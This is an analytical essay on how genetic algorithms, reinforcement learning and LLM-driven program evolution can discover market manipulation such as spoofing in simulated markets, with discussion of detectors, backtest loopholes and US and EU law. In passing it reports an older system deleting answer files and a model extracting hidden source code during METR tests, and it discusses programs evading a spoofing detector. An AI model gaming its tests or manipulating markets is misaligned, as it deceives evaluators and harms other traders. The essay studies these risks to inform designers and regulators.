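The table can't show which method is best, because the three had different numbers of tries and Claude Code's results depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. With a slightly different prompt, it raised the 2024 profit by only 49%, compared with 607% in the run shown here.

### Spoofing on a small grid

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study when spoofing is a trader's most profitable choice. The market is a grid three squares wide and two high, and the trader's square represents its holdings of two contracts. Buying the first moves the trader up, and buying the second moves it right. Prices are rising, so the trader wants to reach the top right corner, where it holds the most of both. One of the two middle squares is blocked, which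 represents a contract too thinly traded to buy.

The trader can buy or sell either contract, with or without spoofing, or do nothing. Spoofing can move the block to the other middle square. Suppose the trader is in the top left corner and the block is in the top middle square. The honest route goes down, right, right and up, which takes four steps. A trader who spoofs can move the block and go straight across in two.

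Each step costs 1, and anything that happens a step later counts for 5% less. With no extra penalty, spoofing is the best choice in the top left corner. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found that honest trading becomes best everywhere if a spoofed step costs 4.53 instead of 1. One can reproduce this figure by hand by assuming that the target square pays 1 on every step after the trader arrives. Those payments are worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. A square one step away is then worth 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18, and the same calculation gives 16.1, 14.3 and 12.58 for squares two, three and four steps away. Spoofing at cost c takes the trader from the top left corner to a square worth 18, so it is worth

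0.95 × 18 − c = 17.1 − c

This is more than the honest route's 12.58 when c is below 4.52, so the penalty has to outweigh the value of arriving two steps sooner.

The model contains no other traders for the spoofer to deceive. Spoofing is one of the available actions, and in the basic version it always works. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this grid because manipulation might not be the best choice on other grids. When they made spoofing less reliable, so that it moved the block half the time or only one time in ten, it remained among the best actions in some squares, partly because many spoofed steps carry the same penalty as honest ones and lead to the same place.

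The method was value iteration, which calculates the best action in every square from complete knowledge of the rules, so it did not have to discover anything either. The trader has nine possible actions in each of eight situations, counting both positions of the block, which makes about 43 million policies. A genetic algorithm with the same score would rank the same policies highest. The grid shows how large a penalty has to be to remove a known incentive. Mizuta's experiment is better evidence about discovery because his trader could only buy, sell or wait.

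Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also compared strategies on American share indices over 92-day periods of rising prices. Buying and holding earned 5.8% on average, honest active trading 6.9%, and spoofing 7.7%. But recorded index prices can't respond to a false order, so spoofing's advantage must come from the effect the researchers assumed it would have.

### A reward from outside the market

A trader may also have a reason to push the price other than the profit on its trades. In the earlier example with linear price impact, buying nine shares one at a time raises the price from 100 to 109, and the trader loses 9 on the round trip if it sells them the same way. Suppose the trader also owns a contract that pays 10 for every point the price is above 100 just after the ninth purchase. The contract pays 90, so the trader makes 81 overall.

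No round trip is profitable by itself in this market, so a search scored only on trading profit would not favor strategies that push the price. If the score includes the contract, any competent method should find the manipulation. Changing what the trader owns is enough to make manipulation profitable, even if the market and the search method stay the same.

### How a language model replaces random mutation

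Genetic programming changes a rule by replacing a random branch, regardless of what the branch does. In LLM-driven evolution, the candidates are ordinary computer programs, and a language model receives one with its results and a request to improve it. MadEvolve's prompts also include the best program so far, other recent high scorers, and some programs that work differently. About 70% of the requests ask for a local edit and 30% for a complete rewrite. Some requests ask the model to combine ideas from several programs, which replaces crossover. A backtest scores the new program, and the system adds it to one of five populations that occasionally exchange their best members.

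A language model can make changes that random mutation would almost never produce. In the run that evolved only how the program places orders, the best version estimates how likely an order is to trade at different prices and how much it might lose to better-informed traders. It also runs a small search for the best price every minute. The language model's ability to make such changes helps explain how MadEvolve made large gains with only 743 to 1,059 candidates per run, compared with Mizuta's 15 million simulations, although those were for a different problem.

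Gemini 3 Pro improved on the parent program in 40% of its attempts and GPT-5.2 in 8%. The best program in each run descended from edits by at least three models.

*QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolves whole research attempts, each running from a market hypothesis through a formula and its code to a backtest. To mutate an attempt, the model looks for the step most responsible for a poor result and redoes the work from there. To cross several attempts, it combines their most successful parts. Removing mutation lowered the annual return from 4.53% to 3.27%, and removing crossover lowered it to 4.02%. Holland gave mutation only a minor role, but his mutations were random rather than aimed at a weak step.

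A language model can also tailor a change to the scoring formula, which random mutation can't do. In one MadEvolve run, Kvasiuk and colleagues evolved the inputs to a price forecast, and part of the score rewarded consistent accuracy from day to day. The best program limited every input to within five standard deviations. According to a comment in its code, the limit was meant to steady that measure. This isn't necessarily gaming, because the measure also improved on the 2025 data, from 0.99 to 1.35. But a genetic algorithm usually needs partial rewards to reach an exploit with several parts, whereas a language model might use the formula to write all the parts at once.

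### Trading strategies from language models

The largest MadEvolve search evolved the forecast and the trading strategy together. Over 743 candidates, the 2024 profit rose from $83,000 to $1.85 million, and the winning program earned $724,000 in the held-out period from January to 10 October 2025. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 8.85 in 2024 to 5.65 in 2025, which was still the highest 2025 ratio of any MadEvolve run. After about 109 candidates, the leading program would have lost money in 2025, and the search did not replace it until candidate 135.

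Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that luck can't explain the result, since the 2025 profit is 45 standard deviations above the original program's. But they took the standard deviation from the original program, and the evolved one traded 15 times as much. If luck grows in proportion to trading volume, the gain is about three standard deviations. That is still fairly strong evidence against luck, because the search never used the 2025 data, but it doesn't rule out flaws that the 2024 and 2025 backtests share.

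One such flaw may be in the data. The evolved inputs doubled the forecast's R², the share of price variation it explains, from 0.0021 to 0.0043. Claude Code raised R² to 0.0105. Kvasiuk and colleagues consider these values rather high and suspect that combining prices from several exchanges created patterns that don't exist on any single exchange. If so, both searches found the same data artefact. The improvement persisted in 2025 data, but the prices in it were combined in the same way.

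The impact formula also appears to contain a loophole. It takes the square root of each trade's size separately and makes part of each price change permanent, a combination that Huberman and Stanzl proved allows profitable round trips. If a program buys $100,000 of Bitcoin in 100 equal pieces, one a minute, and then sells it all in one order, the permanent part of the formula adds about $14 to the program's score under the published settings, less than the $30 in fees. With 1,000 pieces, it adds about $52, so the round trip makes a profit even if the recorded price of Bitcoin never changes.

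That profit is tiny compared with what the evolved programs earned, and no such pattern appears in their published descriptions. The loophole is so small partly because the published code limits each order to $100,000. If a program could buy $1 million in 1,000 pieces and sell it in one order, the formula would add about $1,650 to its score, while the fees would be $300.

*AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026) evolves both share-trading programs and the instructions that tell a language model how to improve them. The best set of instructions had a reported annual Sharpe ratio of 5.60, compared with an average of 1.21 across all the sets. Evolving programs with fixed instructions gave 5.71, though with only a third of the daily return. The 5.60 was measured over only 30 trading days, which gives it a standard error of about 2.9, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero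 to 11.

The test periods were not fully held out, either. The system tests each set of instructions on days that its programs have not seen, but it then uses those results to choose which instructions survive. Every trade costs 0.1% regardless of its size, so the test does not model how larger trades move the price further. Sharma and Shroff do not say how many programs they tried in total.

The researchers describe a simple exploit. In early trials that also required programs to limit risk, a program could satisfy the limits perfectly by never trading. They changed the score to a weighted sum, with 70% for total return and 30% for doing well across many shares. Even then, one search went eight generations without a trade. The model kept adding conditions to make its programs more robust until no situation met all of them. This was a failed search rather than an exploit, because programs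 that never traded earned nothing.

QuantaAlpha evolves formulas that predict which of 300 large Chinese stocks will do best. About 150 formulas passed its checks, and a standard machine-learning model combined them into one forecast. In the test period, from 2022 to December 2025, the average correlation between forecasts and returns was 0.0472, and the annual return was 4.68%. Three neural networks that didn't use a language model had higher returns, including one that returned 6.81% with a smaller maximum loss. Han and colleagues say that real use would require more modelling of transaction costs.

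They also note that noisy backtests can lead this kind of search to chance correlations. Their system therefore rejects formulas that are too complex or too similar to existing ones, and a language model checks that each formula matches the hypothesis behind it. Performance began to decline after roughly 15 rounds of searching. Kvasiuk and colleagues had a similar problem in early runs, where programs fitted 2024 data closely but failed on later data, so they penalised any program with more than about 15 to 20 adjustable numbers.

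| | Held-out data | Candidates | Price impact | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadEvolve (Kvasiuk and colleagues) | January to 10 October 2025 | 743 to 1,059 per run | Square-root formula | Probable false patterns in the combined prices |
| AlgoEvolve (Sharma and Shroff) | Later trading days, which also helped to choose the instructions | Total not given | Flat 0.1% cost per trade | Never trading satisfied the risk limits |
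| QuantaAlpha (Han and colleagues) | 2022 to December 2025 | About 150 formulas kept | Needs more cost modelling before real use | Tendency to drift towards chance correlations |

### When the model remembers the test period

Holding data back from a search doesn't remove it from the language model's training text. Random mutations contain no information about the test period, but a model trained on text from that period may have learned which companies prospered, when prices crashed and which kinds of strategy worked. If it writes a program that buys chipmakers, the program may do well in both the training and the test period because the outcome was in the model's training text.

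The model doesn't need to remember prices for this to matter. Suppose there are 32 kinds of strategy, none with real skill, and the model has read which one did best over a four-year test. A Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the best of 32 will be about two standard deviations above zero. If the model writes that kind of strategy, its measured Sharpe ratio over the same four years will be about 1. The researcher sees one strategy succeed on held-out data but doesn't see the other 31 trials, which took place in the market and in the text the model read.

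QuantaAlpha's language models all came out in 2025, so their training data probably covers much of the 2022–2025 test period. *Cognitive Alpha Mining via LLM-Driven Code-Based Evolution* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem, since it tested formulas on data from 2021 to 2024 using a model released in 2025. MadEvolve's held-out data ended in October 2025, and some of its runs used Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. The results on these periods can't rule out that the models had memorized something useful, though none of this proves that they had.

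Results from 2023 show how hard it can be to tell whether a language model's memory of the test period helped. Investors in Chinese shares turned from large companies to smaller ones that year, and the forecasts of rival methods deteriorated sharply while QuantaAlpha's held up. Han and colleagues credit formulas that use lasting features of trading, such as the gap between one day's close and the next day's open. A language model trained on text about 2023 might have produced the same formulas. However, two rival systems using the same language models had lower correlations over the whole test period. With GPT-5.2, their correlations were 0.0286 and 0.0347, against QuantaAlpha's 0.0472. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain QuantaAlpha's lead over them, although it could have helped all three against methods without a language model.

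Some designs make it harder for the model to rely on memory. A formula that uses only prices and volumes can't refer to a company by name, though the model can still choose a type of formula that did well according to its training data. Sharma and Shroff go further by hiding the companies' names and dividing each day's prices by the first price of the day, which makes it much harder to recognise a particular share.

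Testing on prices from after the model's training ended is safer still, but a worse result there could also mean that the market has changed. Strategies from an ordinary genetic algorithm can serve as a control. If the language model's strategies fell from a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 before the end of training to 0.6 afterwards, while the genetic algorithm's fell from 1.2 to 1.0, the market change would seem to account for a fall of about 0.2, and the remaining 0.7 may be due to memory. The comparison would need many strategies and a long period after training, because Sharpe ratios are noisy.

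Checks on the code can't replace this. Liu and colleagues test every formula for leaked information, and a separate agent judges whether it makes economic sense. But a formula that the model chose based on what it learned about 2023 in training may contain no future data, so it would pass the leak test. By default, the judging agent uses the same language model as the agents that write the formulas, so it may tend to accept their explanations.

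### What the search method changes

None of these LLM-driven systems reported market manipulation, but none ran its search in a market where the kind Mizuta found could work. MadEvolve's impact formula charges a program for moving the price, but no other traders react. These results therefore don't show whether LLM-driven evolution is less likely than a genetic algorithm to produce manipulation.

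The method does affect what a strategy can do once an exploit exists. Mizuta's list of 800 actions can't react to the price, so it can push the price up only at fixed times. A neural network can wait for a favourable moment. A program written by a language model can also keep records, run calculations and perhaps interfere with the test itself. GenProg, an older method, deleted the answer files, and GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's tests.

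MadEvolve guards against some of this by letting the model edit only marked sections of the code, so it can't rewrite the data loading or the profit calculation. Kvasiuk and colleagues say this ensures that better scores come from better algorithms, but a program can still profit from existing flaws, such as false patterns in the data or a flawed rule for filling orders.

Programs written by a language model have the advantage that people can read them. A reader can't tell from a network's 530 weights why it buys, but an evolved program has named settings and comments, such as the one about steadying a measure in the score. MadEvolve also produces a report on how its best program differs from the original, and Kvasiuk and colleagues found these reports invaluable for judging whether a high score reflected a real idea or overfitting. But a comment is only the model's description of the code,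 so a reader still has to check what the code does.

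## What can designers and regulators do about it?

The designer of a search can change the test, limit what the strategies can do, penalise unwanted trades, or examine the winner before using it. Each option stops some exploits but misses others, and most reduce profit or take more computing time. Regulators are in a weaker position because they usually see only the orders that reach the market, and many of their rules depend on what a person intended.

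### Training without price impact

Mizuta argues that unintended manipulation is not a concern if a program learns only from backtests, where its trades never move the price.

If a program keeps learning once it trades for real, it can find strategies that it could not find in the backtest, because its orders now move actual prices. As early as 2010, a Citigroup executive called the bank's trading program "self-learning" and said its strategy kept adjusting itself, as quoted in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (Scopino, 2016).

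A backtest without price impact also understates the cost of large trades. One compromise is to charge each trade for its own impact, then return the price to the recorded one before the next trade. Suppose a trade of n shares shifts the price by n. If the recorded price is 100, buying one share costs 101 and selling it brings in 99. Large trades then cost more per share than small ones, and a strategy can't profit from moving the price because the change is gone before its next trade.

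The compromise understates the cost of splitting an order. Buying nine shares at once costs 109 each, 81 more in total than at the recorded price, while buying them one at a time costs only 9 more in total. If the impact of each purchase lasted, buying them one at a time would cost 45 more, so a search would favor strategies that split orders and would overstate their profit.

### Varying the simulated market

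Mizuta's search could fit one fixed sequence of random numbers. Drawing new numbers in each generation would prevent this, but it would not remove a flaw that is present in every run.

Varying the market's rules, such as the formula for price impact, helps more. Suppose a trick gains 1,000 in one version of the simulator and loses 100 in each of four others. It gains 120 on average, so a search that scores strategies on their average result will still favour it. A search that scores strategies on their worst result will give the trick −100 and drop it.

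Requiring a strategy to succeed in all five versions of the simulated market takes five times as many simulations as testing it in one, and it favours cautious strategies. It also rejects a good strategy that fails in one unrealistic version. And if all five versions contain traders who chase rising prices, buying to start a trend may be profitable in every one.

### Taking away the means

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tests several ways to stop a program from learning to spoof. Its artificial market has 1,010 programmed traders. Ten of them predict short-term price moves from the bids and asks waiting in the order book, which makes them easy to fool. A spoofer buys shares, then places large bids slightly below the best one. The ten order-book traders mistake these bids for strong demand and bid the price up. The spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the false bids.

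Byrd replaced this hand-written spoofer with a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program could hold only a set number of shares, so it could not raise its profit just by trading more. In one version, it could only buy immediately, sell what it held, or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not cancel orders. This version earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on only 5% of days.

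Another version could also leave bids waiting, cancel them, and replace them when the price moved. Byrd rewarded it only for profit, and it learned to spoof, earning about $121,000 a day with orders of 1,500 shares. Like Mizuta's experiment, this shows that a program can discover manipulation without being told to manipulate, although Byrd made the discovery easier. He had already checked that a fixed strategy could spoof profitably with these actions, and one of them cancels old bids and places new ones near the market price, as a spoofer needs to do.

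Restricting the program's actions works against spoofing, but the program loses nearly all the profit it could have made, along with the honest uses of waiting bids. The restriction also doesn't prevent other kinds of manipulation. Mizuta's trader could only buy, sell or do nothing, and it still inflated the price and sold to trend-followers. Byrd's program couldn't do this because his market had no trend-followers and the program couldn't build up a large holding.

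### Penalising what a detector recognises

Nobody has a formula that separates spoofing from honest trading, so Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing. The network takes a trader's last 20 actions in the order book as input and outputs a number Θ between 0 (honest trading) and 1 (spoofing). Its training and test data came from 2.6 million simulated sequences, about 3% of them from the hand-written spoofer. On the test data, the network missed one of about 16,900 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of more than 500,000 others.

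Byrd then gave the learning program all its actions back and used the detector in two ways. In one, he reduced the reward r for each profitable sale:

r′ = r (1 − Θ)

In the other, he left the reward alone and changed how the program chooses. The program gives each action a value Q, its estimate of the long-run reward, and picks an action with a probability proportional to

exp[Q (1 − Θ)]

where Θ is the detector's reading if the program takes that action next.

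| Program | Average profit per day | Average detector reading | Average loss per day of an order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rule | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learner with three actions | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| The same, with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| The same, with adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

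The last column excludes the order-book trader with the fastest connection to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately. The third row gives the learner's profit with orders of 2,500 shares, about half of what it earned with orders of 1,500.

Byrd concludes that the guided programs made good profits without learning to spoof, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that they mostly stopped doing what the detector recognises. They still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the order-book traders, whom spoofing hurts, still lost almost 50 times as much as they did against the three-action learner.

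The explanation may be innocent, since honest bids that wait in the order book also influence traders who read it. None of Byrd's honest strategies used waiting bids, so he had nothing suitable to compare the guided programs with. But the programs may instead have been spoofing in a way the detector misses. One way to find out would be to count how many of their waiting bids traded and how many they cancelled just after selling.

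The detector's test score is weak evidence on this point, because every example of spoofing came from one hand-written strategy with different settings. The detector's only inputs are also whether each action places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or sell. Market makers on real exchanges, who continuously offer to buy and sell, also cancel many orders. Byrd mentions earlier research that trained a spoofer to disguise its activity as market making. He acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

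The two formulas also penalize spoofing less than they appear to, because reducing a reward can make spoofing less profitable but never turns it into a loss. If the detector's reading had stayed at 0.755, the spoofing learner's $61,764 would have counted as about $15,000, still far more than $405.

Adjusting the choices doesn't rule out any action either. Suppose the program assigns a value of 2 to a spoofing action and 1 to an honest one. Without the detector, it spoofs 73% of the time. If the detector gives the spoofing action a Θ of 1, meaning certainty, the program still spoofs 27% of the time. When the values are negative, the formula makes spoofing more likely. If the spoofing action is worth −2 and the honest one −1, the same detector raises the chance of spoofing from 27% to 73%. A designer who wanted to forbid the action would set its probability to zero.

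A genetic algorithm could use such a detector by giving the lowest possible fitness to any genome the detector flags. The search would then keep the most profitable of the unflagged genomes, including any that manipulate the market in a way that is new to the detector.

### Examining the winner

Mizuta recognised manipulation by studying the winning list's trades alongside the formula that produced the other traders' forecasts. Only a simulation can be explained this clearly, because nobody can look up why each trader on a real exchange placed an order.

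An easier check is to run the market with and without the strategy and compare the other traders' results. According to Byrd's figures, when the learner spoofed with orders of 2,500 shares, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. The learner collected less than 1% of that, so its profit was a poor measure of the disruption. Nearly all the rest went to the other 1,000 programmed traders, whom the order-book traders normally exploit.

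Other traders' losses don't prove manipulation, though. An honest competitor also takes profits from its rivals, and here most traders were better off when the learner spoofed. A designer who uses this check has to decide which losses matter.

A designer can test which features of the simulator an exploit depends on by removing one at a time and repeating the search. With a search as large as Mizuta's, doing this for four features would take another 60 million simulation runs. If an exploit can use either of two features, removing just one would hardly change the profit, and the designer would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of the four features would avoid this mistake, but it would take 225 million additional runs instead of 60 million.

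### Evolving the market's own rules

The people who write a market's rules can also use evolutionary search. In *Co-evolutionary auction mechanism design*, Phelps, McBurney and colleagues describe the rules as hosts and the trading strategies as parasites. They hope the rules will evolve defences against any greedy strategies that evolve.

One simulated electricity market has three buyers, three sellers and an auctioneer, who sets the price for each matched pair. Genetic programming evolves a separate population of 100 strategies for each of the seven. Each trader's strategies are scored on that trader's profit, and the auctioneer's on the total profit. When the traders evolved under a standard pricing rule, they earned an average of 74.3% of the maximum total profit. When the pricing rule evolved as well, the average rose to 94.5%.

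This doesn't show that the standard rule was bad. Phelps and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study of the same market, in which traders used a simple form of reinforcement learning. Those traders reached 94.6% under the standard rule, with equal numbers and capacities of buyers and sellers. The low figure of 74.3% therefore seems to reflect how the evolved traders bid, and the evolved pricing rule largely compensated for their bidding.

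The evolved rules were also overfitted, because each trader's private value for electricity was the same in every game. If a buyer always values a unit at 20 and a seller can always produce it for 10, the auctioneer can learn to set the price at 15 whatever they bid, which works only until the values change. The score also depended on the private values, which a real auctioneer can't see.

Phelps and colleagues then drew new private values for each game and limited traders and auctioneers to simple linear rules. Efficiency was around 86%, and the pricing rules no longer collapsed into fixed prices. The researchers added the limit to solve a different problem, in which some traders learned to bid so badly that they lost money, the auctioneer adapted to their bids, and its new rule kept the traders from learning better ones. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how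 much each contributed.

Total profit also doesn't measure well how protected an auction is against exploits. In Chen and Yu's auction, a buyer who waited took money from the sellers without reducing total profit, so scoring an auctioneer on total profit would not reward it for stopping this. Phelps and colleagues leave open how to include the division of profits in the auctioneer's fitness.

People can also write the rules themselves and compare them in simulations. *A Brief Review of recent Artificial Market Simulation (Agent-Based Model, ABM) Studies* (Mizuta, 2016, last revised November 2025) covers tests of price limits, restrictions on short selling, the smallest allowed price step, and auctions that match orders in batches. Such simulations can isolate the effect of one rule and cover situations that have never occurred. An exchange could also search for profitable strategies under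 each of two rules. If the best manipulation found earned much less under one rule, that would be a reason to prefer that rule, although the search might have missed a more profitable manipulation.

### When the law looks for intent

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This rule works against people. According to Byrd, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces it, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a settlement of $920 million. But under the commission's guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, so Byrd thinks a program's inadvertent spoofing may not break the rule.

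Most of the relevant US rules require at least recklessness. Gregory Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, explains that under the law only a human's state of mind counts (Scopino, 2014). If a program spoofs or trades with itself, and the people involved neither intended this nor were reckless, trades that would be illegal for a person might be legal.

His article sets out a scale of standards. Applied to a builder whose search found manipulation unprompted, they would probably work like this:

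| Standard | What the authorities have to show | Is the builder liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The builder meant to manipulate the market | No, unless the builder learned what the program was doing and kept using it |
| Recklessness | The builder was so careless that ignorance is hard to believe | Only if the warning signs were obvious |
| Negligence | The builder failed to take reasonable care | Yes, if a careful builder would have noticed and stopped it |
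| Strict liability | The prohibited trading took place | Yes |

Scopino proposes relying on an existing duty. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires people and firms registered with the commission to supervise their employees diligently, and the courts and the commission appear to decide these cases by whether the firm acted reasonably. The commission has used the regulation against brokers who failed to watch customers' accounts and against currency dealers whose electronic platforms put customers at a disadvantage. As Scopino describes them, neither kind of case involved a strategy that a program had learned. He argues that the regulation could also cover a firm that failed to supervise the staff responsible for such a program.

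But the regulation applies only to registered firms, and traders who lost money can't use it to sue. A firm that supervised its staff properly would escape liability even if its program had manipulated the market. Scopino suggests that the CFTC could add a rule explicitly requiring firms to monitor their programs for trading that resembles prohibited practices.

### The European approach

European Union law depends less on intent. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a law dissertation at the University of Hamburg, explains that criminal prosecution for market manipulation requires proof of intent, but an administrative penalty under the Market Abuse Regulation does not necessarily. In principle, a regulator could therefore fine a firm for what its program did without showing that anyone planned it.

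In practice, the difference from US law is smaller. Azzutti says authorities usually still need evidence of a mental state such as negligence, because manipulative trades can look like legitimate ones.

Negligence is also hard to prove, because it depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen. Azzutti argues that even a program's developers may be unable to predict its behavior. The authorities may also have to divide responsibility among executives, programmers and outside suppliers. When many programs react to each other within fractions of a second, it is hard to prove that one of them caused a particular loss.

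Since Mizuta published his result in 2020, it has been harder for builders to claim that nobody could have foreseen manipulation. They can foresee the general risk even if they may not be able to predict the exact trades.

Enforcement also varies between countries. National authorities apply the rules separately, although a trading program can operate in several countries at once. Some member states, including Germany, have no criminal liability for companies. The European rules also leave out spot currency trades, the kind Neely and colleagues studied with their evolved rules.

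### Whom does a penalty deter?

Azzutti uses the economic theory of deterrence, in which a rational trader compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment. If manipulation earns $1 million and the authorities catch one offender in 20, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make the offence unprofitable on average. Newer versions of the theory hold that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size.

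Fines and the chance of getting caught don't affect a genetic algorithm unless its designer includes them in the fitness formula. Subtracting the expected fine from a strategy's score would be a bad way to do this, because the fine would count as another trading cost and the search would keep any manipulation that earned more than the fine. If the formula also modelled the chance of getting caught, the search would favour manipulation that is hard to detect.

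Penalties therefore have to influence the people who run the search. Azzutti sees a role for penalties on companies as well as individuals, partly because they give a firm a reason to monitor its own trading and report suspicious activity. Penalizing the firm may suit evolved strategies better than trying to find one guilty employee, since the firm chose the fitness formula, paid for the search and kept the profit.

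### Should builders have a duty to prevent manipulation?

US officials have begun to warn about related risks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators, first listed artificial intelligence as a vulnerability in December 2023. In February 2025, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that generative AI programs told to maximise profits might converge on coordinated market manipulation. Neither the council nor Barr was reporting an actual case.

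Mizuta proposes requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. Builders are the obvious choice for this duty because only they can change the fitness formula, run the program in a simulator or look at its trades before it reaches an exchange. The duty would also fill the gap that Scopino describes, because it would apply whether or not the builder intended any manipulation.

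Taken literally, though, it requires a guarantee that no builder can give, because even a thousand clean tests don't prove that a program will never manipulate a market it hasn't seen. Builders would also need to know what to prevent, and neither the law nor Byrd's detector clearly separates manipulation from other trading. Azzutti recommends a clearer legal definition that focuses on harm, but that is hard to write for cases like Byrd's market, where spoofing hurt ten traders and helped a thousand.

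A strict duty could also make builders less careful. The easiest way to avoid creating evidence of manipulation is to train on recorded prices and never test the program in a market that reacts. Such a program wouldn't have learned to manipulate in training, but its builder wouldn't know how its orders affect prices. The case for a new law also still rests on a few simulations whose traders were easy to lead or fool.

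A duty to take specified precautions would avoid some of these problems. Regulators could require builders to test a program in a market with price impact, keep a record of the tests and the fitness formula, and monitor the program's orders once it starts trading. Azzutti proposes broadly similar rules, modeled on the EU's AI Act, that would depend on a system's risk and apply from its design to its use. Firms should be able to afford these precautions if he is right that only well-resourced firms can run the most sophisticated strategies.

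Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require a set of detectors, which firms would use to guide their programs during training. But a firm could end up with a program that manipulates the market in a way none of these detectors catches, and present the clean results as proof of good faith. Some detectors should therefore be kept out of training and used only to test the finished program, just as Allen and Karjalainen held back some prices to test their trading rules. A firm that changes its program after seeing the test results would need new detectors for the next test.
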